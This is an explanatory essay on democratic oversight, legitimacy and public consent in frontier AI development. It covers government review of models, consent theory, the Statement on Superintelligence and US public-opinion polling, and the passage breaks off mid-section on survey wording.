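# Democratic oversight and public consent in frontier AI development

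## Who decides about frontier AI, and what democratic control would mean

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The companies that train these models are called frontier developers. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all sell access to their models. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Laws aimed at frontier developers usually identify them by training compute, the number of these operations used to train a model, and some also consider revenue. Democratic control of frontier AI would mean that the people these models affect could change or stop what the developers do.

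Few organisations train the leading models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, and academia produced one. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The report uses a list from the research group Epoch AI, which hand-picks models for technical advances, historical significance or citations. The list is incomplete and includes many models well below the frontier, so these figures are only a rough guide to concentration at the frontier. Concentration there is probably higher, since few organisations can pay for the largest training runs.

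### Six decisions and who makes them

A developer first decides whether to start a training run, which commits money and computing power. Once the model exists, the company decides on internal deployment, meaning its own use of a model it has not released. In particular, it can use the model to write code and run experiments for AI research, and so help build the model's successor. This may speed up the company's progress without any product launch that outsiders would notice.

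Company executives make all three of these decisions, and outsiders have little information with which to judge them. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose model size, dataset size or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

The company also decides whether to release a model to outsiders, although in the United States the federal government now has a role. An order that President Trump signed in 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review window for developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems. The order did not give the government authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised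 a testing framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A voluntary review can work like a licence if no company wants to be the one that skipped it, and by October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

Someone must also decide who gets access to frontier models. Developers sometimes give a powerful model only to selected organisations, which is called restricted release. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar consortium, Daybreak. In July 2026, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that it does not approve private companies' releases. Both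 statements appear in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a repost of the CNBC story. They may both be true, because officials can let a company decide whether to release a model and still press it about who gets access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a shift of power from the technology giants to the government.

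Nobody decides the overall pace of frontier AI development. It results from developers responding to their rivals, and a company that slows down alone cannot slow the field. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has asked the federal government to impose his proposed rules on all frontier companies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposal received a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

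### Oversight and control

Oversight is the ability to see what a developer does and hold it to account, while control is the ability to change or stop what it does. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) gives a standard account of accountability, in which an organisation provides information, others discuss it, and someone can reward or sanction the organisation. All of this can happen after a model is in use, and a fine at that point does not undo the release, though it may deter the next one.

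The 2026 order provides limited oversight but no formal control. Agencies may examine a model if the developer agrees, but the developer may launch it regardless of what they find. By contrast, if CNBC's sources are right, officials influence who gets access to a model under rules the public cannot read. The government then has some control over access, but the public has very little oversight of the government. Laws that require developers to disclose information mostly add to oversight.

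An overseer also needs some independence. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the US centre for AI safety, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### What makes a decision legitimate

A legitimate decision gives even the people who disagree with it some reason to accept it. Scholars of the European Union long traced legitimacy to two sources. Input legitimacy comes from citizens taking part and governments responding to them, and output legitimacy comes from good results. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued for adding "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is accountable, transparent and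 open to the people it concerns.

Schmidt and Wood note that scholars often treat participation and results as substitutes, so that either can make up for weakness in the other. A fair procedure, by contrast, cannot make up for bad results or weak participation, but a bad procedure can cast doubt on both. Even if the unpublished American framework caught every dangerous model, citizens would still have no way to check that officials had applied the same rules to every company.

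People disagree about whether participation matters apart from its results. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that it does, because listening to people is part of treating them as equals. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues on an algorithm that divided goods among members of a group. People did not think the algorithm was fairer after learning how it worked, but they did after trying other divisions and discussing them, even though 80% of the groups kept the original allocation. Having a say may explain the change, but Wielinga and Buijsman concede that people may simply have satisfied themselves that no better division existed.

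People can take part in decisions about frontier AI by three main routes. The first is to elect representatives who pass laws and supervise regulators. This uses institutions that already exist, but *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) warns that it can get stuck in existing political fights and that it reaches only decisions made inside democratic countries. The second is deliberation, in which a small group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, hears from experts and stakeholders before making recommendations. Its members can come from different countries, but everyone outside the group has to accept being represented by strangers. The third is direct consent, in which the affected people themselves give permission, for instance in a referendum. People who complain that nobody voted for AI are appealing to this standard.

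### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies often say that they are democratising AI, which Seger and colleagues found can mean four different things. Democratising use makes AI tools available to more people. Democratising development helps more people build and modify models, for example by publishing a model for anyone to download. Democratising profits distributes the money from AI more widely, through taxes or a "Windfall Clause", under which a firm commits in advance to give away part of any extremely large profit. Democratising governance gives more people influence over whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared.

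Democratic governance of AI can conflict with wider access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it, and someone could use it to find new toxins. If the public preferred to restrict the tool, governing it democratically would mean that fewer people could use it. They conclude that democratic governance should take priority, because wider access is desirable only if the people it affects would want it.

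Wide access to AI is often confused with democratic control over it. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended releasing its models openly by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". The release gave many people the technology, but the decision was still Stability AI's. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, notes that OpenAI has called for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI. The value of such a call depends on what the process would be allowed to decide.

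### Measuring how much power moves

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for this, partly modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. It starts from a "unilateral authority", a company or government body that can decide something without anyone else's approval. The six Democracy Levels measure how much of that power has passed to a democratic process. The table follows the paper's example of a company that needs rules on how its AI may try to persuade people.

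| Level | What the democratic process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs the company, which chooses when to ask and what to do with the answer | A public panel makes recommendations, and the company interprets them |
| L2 | Specifies a full decision that takes effect by default | The panel writes the rules, and the company can amend or veto them only by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
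| L3 | Binds the company, within the panel's remit and what is feasible | The company must adopt the panel's rules |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition occurs, and binds | Each planned deployment of a new model triggers a fresh process |
| L5 | Governs itself through checks and balances | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to reopen the rules |

On the scale used by Ovadya and colleagues, the big practical step is from L1 to L2, where ignoring the public stops being the default. They place Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, an exercise in gathering public principles for a model, at about L1. Meta's Community Forums on AI are also at L1. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, explain that such consultation can be hollow because the company picks the question, limits the options and judges which recommendations are feasible.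 They want the public to be able to contest decisions from outside as well, which requires the capacity to organise, a separation of powers and independent information.

A high level does not guarantee a good process. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 on individual posts because its rulings on them are binding, but it was not designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately, asking questions such as whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can really bind itself, and whether outsiders can hold it to its promise. A badly run panel with binding power could commit everyone to a bad decision.

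A decision also doesn't automatically move up the scale when it passes from a company to a government office. If White House officials now choose who gets a model, one authority has partly replaced another. This framework counts elections as democratic processes, so the placement is arguable, but voting for president every four years gives people only very indirect influence over who is approved to use a model.

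Ovadya and colleagues do not prescribe a level for every decision, but they see a stronger moral case for sharing power when a decision harms or benefits third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. Major decisions about frontier AI often fit this description. Anyone can decline to use a chatbot, but opting out of a job market or computer network that later models have changed is much harder.

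### The case against wider participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes broader and deeper public participation in decisions about AI. He argues that AI does not create the kind of demand for legitimacy that would justify such participation, and that new participatory processes would duplicate existing institutions. They would also consume resources in ways that lead to injustice, create moral blind spots of their own, and fail to address the injustices that prompted the call for participation. He would rather make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic.

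He argues in part that AI always works inside an institution that already holds the relevant power. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that social networks and search engines have their reach only because of their algorithms. A simpler reply for frontier models is that the institution is often a private company, so its existing power does not provide democratic legitimacy. The charge of duplication is also weak where no public body can make the decision, as with the American review, which cannot block a launch.

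Himmelreich's worry about resources is harder to dismiss. The people with the most at stake may have the least time and money to take part, and open consultations can end up favouring the well organised. Wielinga and Buijsman accept this and suggest paying participants. They add that it is unfair to ask people to take part when their participation could have no effect. Himmelreich's own remedy, better administration, remains sound. Publishing the testing framework and protecting the testing centre's independence, for example, would need no new assembly. But better administration does little about decisions that administrators do not make, such as how a company uses an unreleased model. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight common sceptical arguments they consider misconceptions, while granting that democratisation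 may have real drawbacks.

The most familiar objection is that the public lacks expertise. In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) gives the reasons behind it, which are that scientific truth is established by testing rather than voting, and that public debate about AI swings between exaggerated fear and exaggerated promise. He then argues for a mixture of expert and public judgement. Ovadya and colleagues agree that non-experts should not make technical decisions, but reply that many decisions about AI depend on values. Specialists should judge how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but how much of that risk to accept in exchange for the model's benefits is at least partly a question of values.

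This seems right to a point, but the two questions are hard to separate in practice. Specialists choose which risks to measure and how to describe them, and that shapes what a panel will think acceptable. Ter-Minassian describes this problem in the French climate convention of 2019, where 150 citizens chosen by lot produced 149 proposals. The citizens showed that lay people can work through a complicated subject, but some felt that the experts were steering the discussion. Hearing from experts who disagree with one another would reduce the problem but not remove it.

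Another objection is that AI changes faster than democracies deliberate. Ter-Minassian notes that some high-stakes decisions need an immediate expert response, and Ovadya and colleagues concede that emergencies count against handing a decision over to a democratic process. But many frontier decisions are not emergencies. Ovadya and colleagues sketch a citizens' assembly with 60 hours of deliberation, and Stanford HAI reports that leading models have trained for more than 100 days. Recruiting members and preparing evidence would take more time, so a developer would have to plan the assembly before the training run began. An L4 commitment would help because the trigger and procedure would already be in place. A harder version of the objection is that rivals in undemocratic countries will not wait. Ovadya and colleagues respond that good processes need not be slow, and that democratic governance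 of AI puts into practice the values this race is supposed to protect. Their response gives a reason to accept some delay, but it does not show that the delay would be harmless.

Secrecy also makes oversight difficult, because a public panel cannot judge what it is not allowed to see. Developers guard their methods from competitors, and a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help an attacker. These are good reasons to withhold the details of certain tests, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the rules for conducting them. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right asked the White House in September 2026 to publish its framework. The large companies had read it in a preview that mostly left out open-source developers. Where some evidence has to stay confidential, the public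 depends on evaluators who can see it and who take instructions from neither the developer nor the officials making the decision.

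## Can a public consent to the risks of frontier AI?

Consent, or permission from the people affected, changes what others may do to them. A surgeon who cuts a patient without permission is committing assault. Approval in a survey doesn't have the same effect as consent, since someone can think an operation is a good idea without having agreed to have it.

Some people in the field think AI could kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks it is over 10% within the next decade. These are personal judgements, not estimates based on past cases. But even if the true risk is a tenth as large, few people would knowingly accept it from another industry.

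### What valid consent requires

Medicine has the most developed rules on consent. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent essential for experiments on people and let subjects stop taking part. Medical ethics now generally requires that people be competent to decide, know what matters to the choice, and be able to refuse or later withdraw. It is plausible to compare the public with research subjects. Amodei told CBS News in 2025, "I think it is an experiment", and said Anthropic was trying to put guardrails on it.

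The first condition is information. A surgeon can tell a patient how earlier operations went, but nobody has built a superintelligence before. Consent is still possible, because patients join trials of new drugs after hearing that the effects are unknown. But those patients need to hear what the researchers know, and the public hears little about models that companies use only internally. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that even if powerful AI were a year or two away, "the average person on the street has no idea".

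Freedom to refuse is harder to provide. A patient can avoid the risks of an operation by declining it, but a person who declines frontier AI faces the same danger as everyone else. Refusal protects that person only if it stops the project for everybody, so people can refuse effectively only together, through a law or a vote.

Most adults could understand the risks of frontier AI well enough to consent to them, given good explanations. Patients can consent to treatment without medical training, as long as they understand its main consequences. Children and people not yet born cannot consent. Parents normally decide for their children, but research rules limit the risks they can accept on a child's behalf.

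Whether a public can withdraw its consent depends on what it consented to. A government can halt a training run halfway or narrow a restricted release, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or reverse human extinction. A public might therefore validly consent to one reversible step at a time, even if it could not validly consent to the whole course of development in advance.

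### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

People give express consent when they say yes, for instance by signing a form or voting in a referendum. They give tacit consent through their conduct. John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that even someone travelling on a country's roads tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Using a chatbot may show that someone accepts the product, but not that they accept the risks of its successors.

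Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Doctors rely on something like it when they treat an unconscious patient. But Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weaker kind. The claim that people would agree to AI development if they understood its benefits may be a good argument for development, but it is a poor substitute for asking them, since they can answer and an unconscious patient cannot.

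A majority vote authorises a decision, and a fair procedure gives the losers a reason to accept it, but they have still not consented to it. Locke thought that a majority could decide for everyone only after people had unanimously agreed to form a political society. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick illustrated the difference between having a vote and consenting with the story of a slave who passes from one master to ten thousand. The masters vote on what he must do and eventually let him vote too, and Nozick asks at what point he stopped being a slave.

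Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, similarly worries that if people voted on what a superintelligence should do, the majority could force its wishes on everyone else. He would still like a vote on whether companies may build unsafe superintelligence. These positions are consistent if blocking a project wrongs its supporters less than approving it wrongs the people it endangers. That is usually true, though someone dying of a disease that AI might cure could fairly disagree.

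### Why everyone's consent is too much to ask

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Imposing Risks* (1985), considers the everyday risks that people impose on one another. Lighting a gas stove creates a tiny chance of an explosion that kills a neighbour, yet people light their stoves without asking their neighbours for consent. If every risk needed the consent of everyone exposed to it, one person could stop a whole street from cooking or a whole city from driving. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson doubts that a right against being harmed implies a right against every risk of harm.

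Playing Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger clearly wrongs them, even if the gun doesn't fire. But Nozick conceded that theories of natural rights offer no principled way to say which probabilities of harm are too high. He considered letting people impose risks if they compensated the victims, and found two problems. People would live in fear of the harms, even though they would later be compensated. And if the payment only makes up for the loss, the person imposing the risk keeps the entire gain, whereas in an ordinary sale the victim could have bargained for a share.

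T. M. Scanlon replaces actual consent with a test of justification. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The test compares the objections of individuals, so small benefits to many people do not simply add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. Scanlon originally held that a low probability of harm does not weaken the victim's complaint, but affects how much care others must take. He later accepted that people could judge a principle by their chances of benefit or harm under it before the outcome is known. This change matters for AI because the possible loss is enormous and its probability is disputed.

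In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others. He argues that this right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each also gains from being allowed to drive. Frontier AI fits this model badly at present. A few companies create the risk, most people create no comparable risk in return, and nothing guarantees that each person will share in the benefits. Distributing the benefits better would help, but a fair exchange also requires that the risk be no larger than necessary to produce them.

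### A worked example

Suppose 100 people must decide on a project with a 99% chance of success and a 1% chance of catastrophe. If it succeeds, 60 people each gain $50,000 and the other 40 gain nothing. In a catastrophe, all 100 suffer a loss that each values at $1 million. The 60 accept the project and the 40 refuse.

Each supporter expects to gain 0.99 × $50,000 − 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $39,500. Each opponent expects to lose $10,000. Together, the supporters expect to gain $2.37 million and the opponents to lose $400,000, for an expected net gain of $1.97 million.

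| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Stop | One refusal would be enough, and there are 40 |
| Majority rule | Go ahead | 60 votes beat 40, and nobody owes the losers anything |
| Reasonable rejection | Stop the project as proposed | The opponents can point to a fairer version with compensation |
| Compensation | Go ahead if the supporters pay first | $10,000 for each opponent costs $400,000, which the supporters can afford |

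Opponents can reasonably reject the project if they are not paid, because each has a stronger complaint against going unpaid than any supporter has against paying. Payment would cost each supporter about $6,667 and relieve each opponent of an expected loss of $10,000. On Scanlon's earlier view, even payment might not be enough, because someone who could lose $1 million can also demand that the project take every reasonable precaution.

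The compensation has to come before the project starts, since a catastrophe could leave nobody to pay or be paid. It also has to be high enough for the opponents to accept. The $10,000 only makes up for their expected loss, and some of them might refuse to risk their children's lives at any price. If the supporters paid those people anyway and went ahead, those people would be compensated for the risk but still would not have consented to it.

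### Who counts as the public

The example assumed that the 100 people were the only ones at risk. Now suppose that 300 people across the border face the same 1% danger and would gain nothing from success. The vote at home is still 60 to 40, but the 300 people expect to lose $3 million in total, which turns the overall gain of $1.97 million into a loss of $1.03 million. The supporters can no longer afford to compensate everyone else, since that would cost $3.4 million and they expect to gain only $2.37 million.

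Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin pointed out that who is actually affected depends on what the voters decide, so nobody can use that group to determine who may vote. He therefore argued for including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Goodin thought this was right in principle but recognised that it was impractical. Countries could instead limit their own power to harm outsiders, or compensate those they harm.

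Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, adopts a version of the principle for AI, but thinks states are very unlikely to give foreigners a vote. He adds that it is hard to work out whom an activity affects and how much, and that the answer may change quickly. This is a serious problem for most uses of AI, but less so for a risk of extinction, which affects everyone. Organisers of a proposed global citizens' assembly would still have to deal with states' reluctance to give foreigners a vote.

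A rival principle would give a say only to people subject to a government's laws. This would be easier to administer, but it would leave a Kenyan or a Peruvian without a say in an American decision that could kill them. American voters can authorise their government to accept a risk to Americans, but it is hard to see how they could authorise it to accept the same risk for everyone else.

Future people cannot vote, and today's decisions affect which of them will exist. A representative can speak for them, as the Future Generations Commissioner does in Wales, but cannot consent for them because they did not choose that representative. They also have interests both for and against developing AI, since they would benefit from cures it helped to find but would never be born if it caused extinction. The present generation can at least prefer decisions that later generations could reverse.

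### "No one voted for this"

In November 2025 the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei answered, according to Fortune (2025). He had just said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few people making these decisions, and he called for regulation.

Companies ask the public how a model should behave, but never whether it should exist. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) thinks this leaves out the most important choice. He argues that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build a technology meant to replace human workers. Amodei instead went ahead while believing that it threatened extinction, which Lovely calls a "nonconsensual choice to gamble with all of our lives". Lovely asks whether any public would allow AI systems to improve themselves if asked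 through a citizens' assembly or a Brexit-scale referendum.

Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, calls the companies' conduct a form of tyranny. Torres compares them to an imagined fertiliser company in Toronto that announces its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop such a company. Torres wants people of every nation and culture to take part in the design from the start, and rejects any promise that democracy will follow superintelligence.

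Amodei's answers in 2026 were mostly about how democracies should govern AI once it exists. He told Patel that representative governments could in theory help write the principles that guide Anthropic's model, Claude, but that he "wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow". He preferred to start with transparency rules and then legislate quickly as evidence of specific dangers appeared. He also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws when the federal government had no plan of its own. He thought democracies should have the stronger bargaining position when countries negotiate the rules for powerful AI.

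Lovely quotes an exchange from September in which Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. Amodei said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. When Kent asked whether he would hand over the company, he said he was not sure about "handing over", but favoured some form of joint governance by elected governments, which would take years to arrange.

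The worry about control by a single government is reasonable, and control by several would fit the all-affected principle better than American control. But Lovely points out that Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year, well before joint governance would be ready. Slow legislatures are a reason to design faster procedures or delay the riskiest steps, but they do not give a company permission to proceed in the meantime.

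Developers also argue in their defence that rivals will build the technology anyway, perhaps less carefully. If so, a company might reduce the total danger by taking part. That could justify its conduct on Scanlon's test, because people might have no reasonable objection to a company that made them safer. The public still would not have consented, and the company would need evidence that its participation does not speed up the race.

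The critics' arguments also have gaps. Lovely says that nobody would vote for this, and Torres says that "of course" people do not want the future the companies are pursuing. Claims that the public would refuse need evidence, just as claims that it would consent do. Voters might reject a referendum on replacing everyone's job but approve one on using the same technology to cure cancer. Torres's fertiliser comparison also leaves out the benefits and the competitors. It works better as a point about institutions, since regulators would have the power to stop a fertiliser company.

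Elected governments know about frontier AI and have mostly let it proceed. A law that permitted development under stated conditions would be much stronger authorisation than this inaction, because a legislature that has not acted may be divided, badly informed or under pressure from the industry. Treating its silence as authorisation resembles the appeal to tacit consent that Hume mocked.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

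The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public has given its "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama.

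Experts and the public would both have to agree before the Statement's prohibition could be lifted. This matches the ordinary requirements of consent fairly well, because scientists would supply the information and the public would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. At present a company may proceed unless someone stops it, but under the prohibition it would have to wait for permission.

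"Buy-in" is a vague word for that permission. The Statement does not specify which country's public must agree, how large a majority counts as strong or who would measure it. It could be read as requiring only a favourable opinion poll or as requiring a referendum, and neither would give the dissenting minority a veto. It also leaves open what should happen if the public changed its mind after the prohibition ended, when the technology might already exist. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said in Hardin's release that developers had not asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and "We did". He was referring to a poll of Americans, which is evidence of their opinions rather than humanity's.

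It is unclear even what would be prohibited. The Statement's introduction describes systems that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but Hardin's release has "most cognitive tasks". A system that was better than people at most tasks but very poor at a few would meet only the second definition. A regulator would need a criterion it could test before training began.

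*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (Mowshowitz, 2025) describes the policy analyst Dean Ball's objection that any practical version of the prohibition on superintelligence would look much less attractive than the Statement. Ball argued that it would need global enforcement, which could create a dangerous concentration of power. He also could not see how existing AI research would continue if developers had to prove safety first. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate.

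Tegmark's reply is a good defence of signing a statement of principle, but it does not show that governments could enforce this one. Mowshowitz, who signed, sees the statement as a way for people to discover that others share their opposition, with detailed policy to follow. A reader of his post asked whether any technology had ever met both of the statement's conditions. Probably few have, but with most technologies people could still correct their mistakes. The case for requiring agreement in advance is strongest when such correction may be impossible.

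### Consent that nobody can take back

In November 2026 the companies began arguing in public about giving decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that people at Anthropic commonly think humans should hand some decisions over to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman against losing "agency and control" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

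Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as rejecting any sacrifice of "legitimacy or self-determination" for greater efficiency or security. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with his criticism. The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. In February, however, he had told Patel that Anthropic did not want a model that "runs the world on its own".

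Nobody in this exchange defended imposing AI rule on an unwilling public, but whether a willing public could choose it is a harder question. Democracies already delegate decisions, such as when they let a central bank set interest rates, but a legislature can take that power back. A public that chose to give an AI system permanent authority would give up its right to decide, including the right to take that authority back.

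John Stuart Mill considered the individual version in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that a person may not sell himself into slavery because the principle of freedom cannot require that he be free to give up his freedom. Nozick thought a free system would allow such a sale. Even his view would not justify a permanent handover by majority vote, because a person who sells himself binds only himself, while the majority would also bind everyone who voted against it, and their descendants.

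Defenders of permanent commitments can point to constitutions such as Germany's Basic Law, which forbids amendments that would abolish its democratic principles, however large the majority. That clause takes a choice away from later voters to preserve their power over other choices, but a permanent handover to AI would remove that power. Someone might still argue that irrevocability would stop a future dictator from seizing control of a benevolent system. This would be a reason to protect the system against seizure, but it assumes that people can identify a benevolent system and that it will stay benevolent, and they would have no remedy if either assumption were wrong.

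A revocable handover could also become permanent in practice. Amodei distinguishes AI governing people from AI performing tasks, which is sensible for one task at a time. But Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September 2026, and an organisation that relies on AI for most of its work may find it very hard to stop. Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes a case in Kentucky where officials withdrew an error-prone automated system for detecting welfare fraud, but the social workers did not regain the skills they had lost and their work stayed automated. To keep its consent revocable, a public would need people who could still do the work, as well as a legal right to switch the system off.

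## Asking the whole public: surveys, elections and ballot measures

Anyone who claims that the public would accept or refuse frontier AI can check by asking people. Surveys are the cheapest way to ask, but nobody has to act on the answers. Elections decide who makes the laws, and some ballot measures make law directly.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. The table draws on the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026); the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026); Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) and *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026); and *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which reports a poll for the Future of Life Institute.

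| Question | Source and sample | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Gottfried and colleagues: 5,119 adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Too quickly 63%, right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Annenberg Public Policy Center: 1,330 adult citizens, 17 February–20 March 2026 | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |
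| Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | Vigers and Lall: national survey of adults | Keep the rules 80%, develop quickly 9%, not sure 11% |
| How should superhuman AI be developed? | Future of Life Institute: 2,000 adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Never, or not until proven safe and controllable 64%; as quickly as possible 5% |
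| How confident are you that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly? | Gottfried and colleagues: same survey as above | Not too much or no confidence 59% |
| How much do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | Gallup: national survey of adults, 2026 | A lot or some 27%, down from 31% in 2025 |

Other pollsters have found majorities who think AI is moving too fast. The share was 59% in a Fox News poll in January 2026, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, and 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll that May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten still chose careful development, as Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say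 go slow on AI development*.

People agree much less about who should be in charge. In Annenberg's survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation and 15% the states, while 33% were not sure. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. This distrust depends partly on who holds office. Between 2024 and 2026, as the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Vigers and Lall report that 72% want independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% who want the government to do so and 37% the companies.

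The poll on superhuman AI needs scrutiny because the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the poll, reproduces the text respondents read before they answered. They read about enormous benefits as well as extreme risks. But they also read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks, which may have alarmed people who had never considered it.

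Respondents could also support several policies at once. In the same poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. A government cannot do both at the same time, so these answers do not show how many people would choose a pause over strict regulation.

### How wording changes the answers

In 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked Americans in two ways whether they would rather slow AI down or speed it up. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives both results. In the shorter version, 72% wanted to slow down and 8% to speed up. In a more detailed version, the share who wanted to slow down was the same, but 15% wanted to speed up. The extra detail apparently led some undecided people to choose speeding up. Depending on the version, a campaigner could truthfully report that people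 who wanted to slow AI down outnumbered those who wanted to speed it up by nine to one or by less than five to one.

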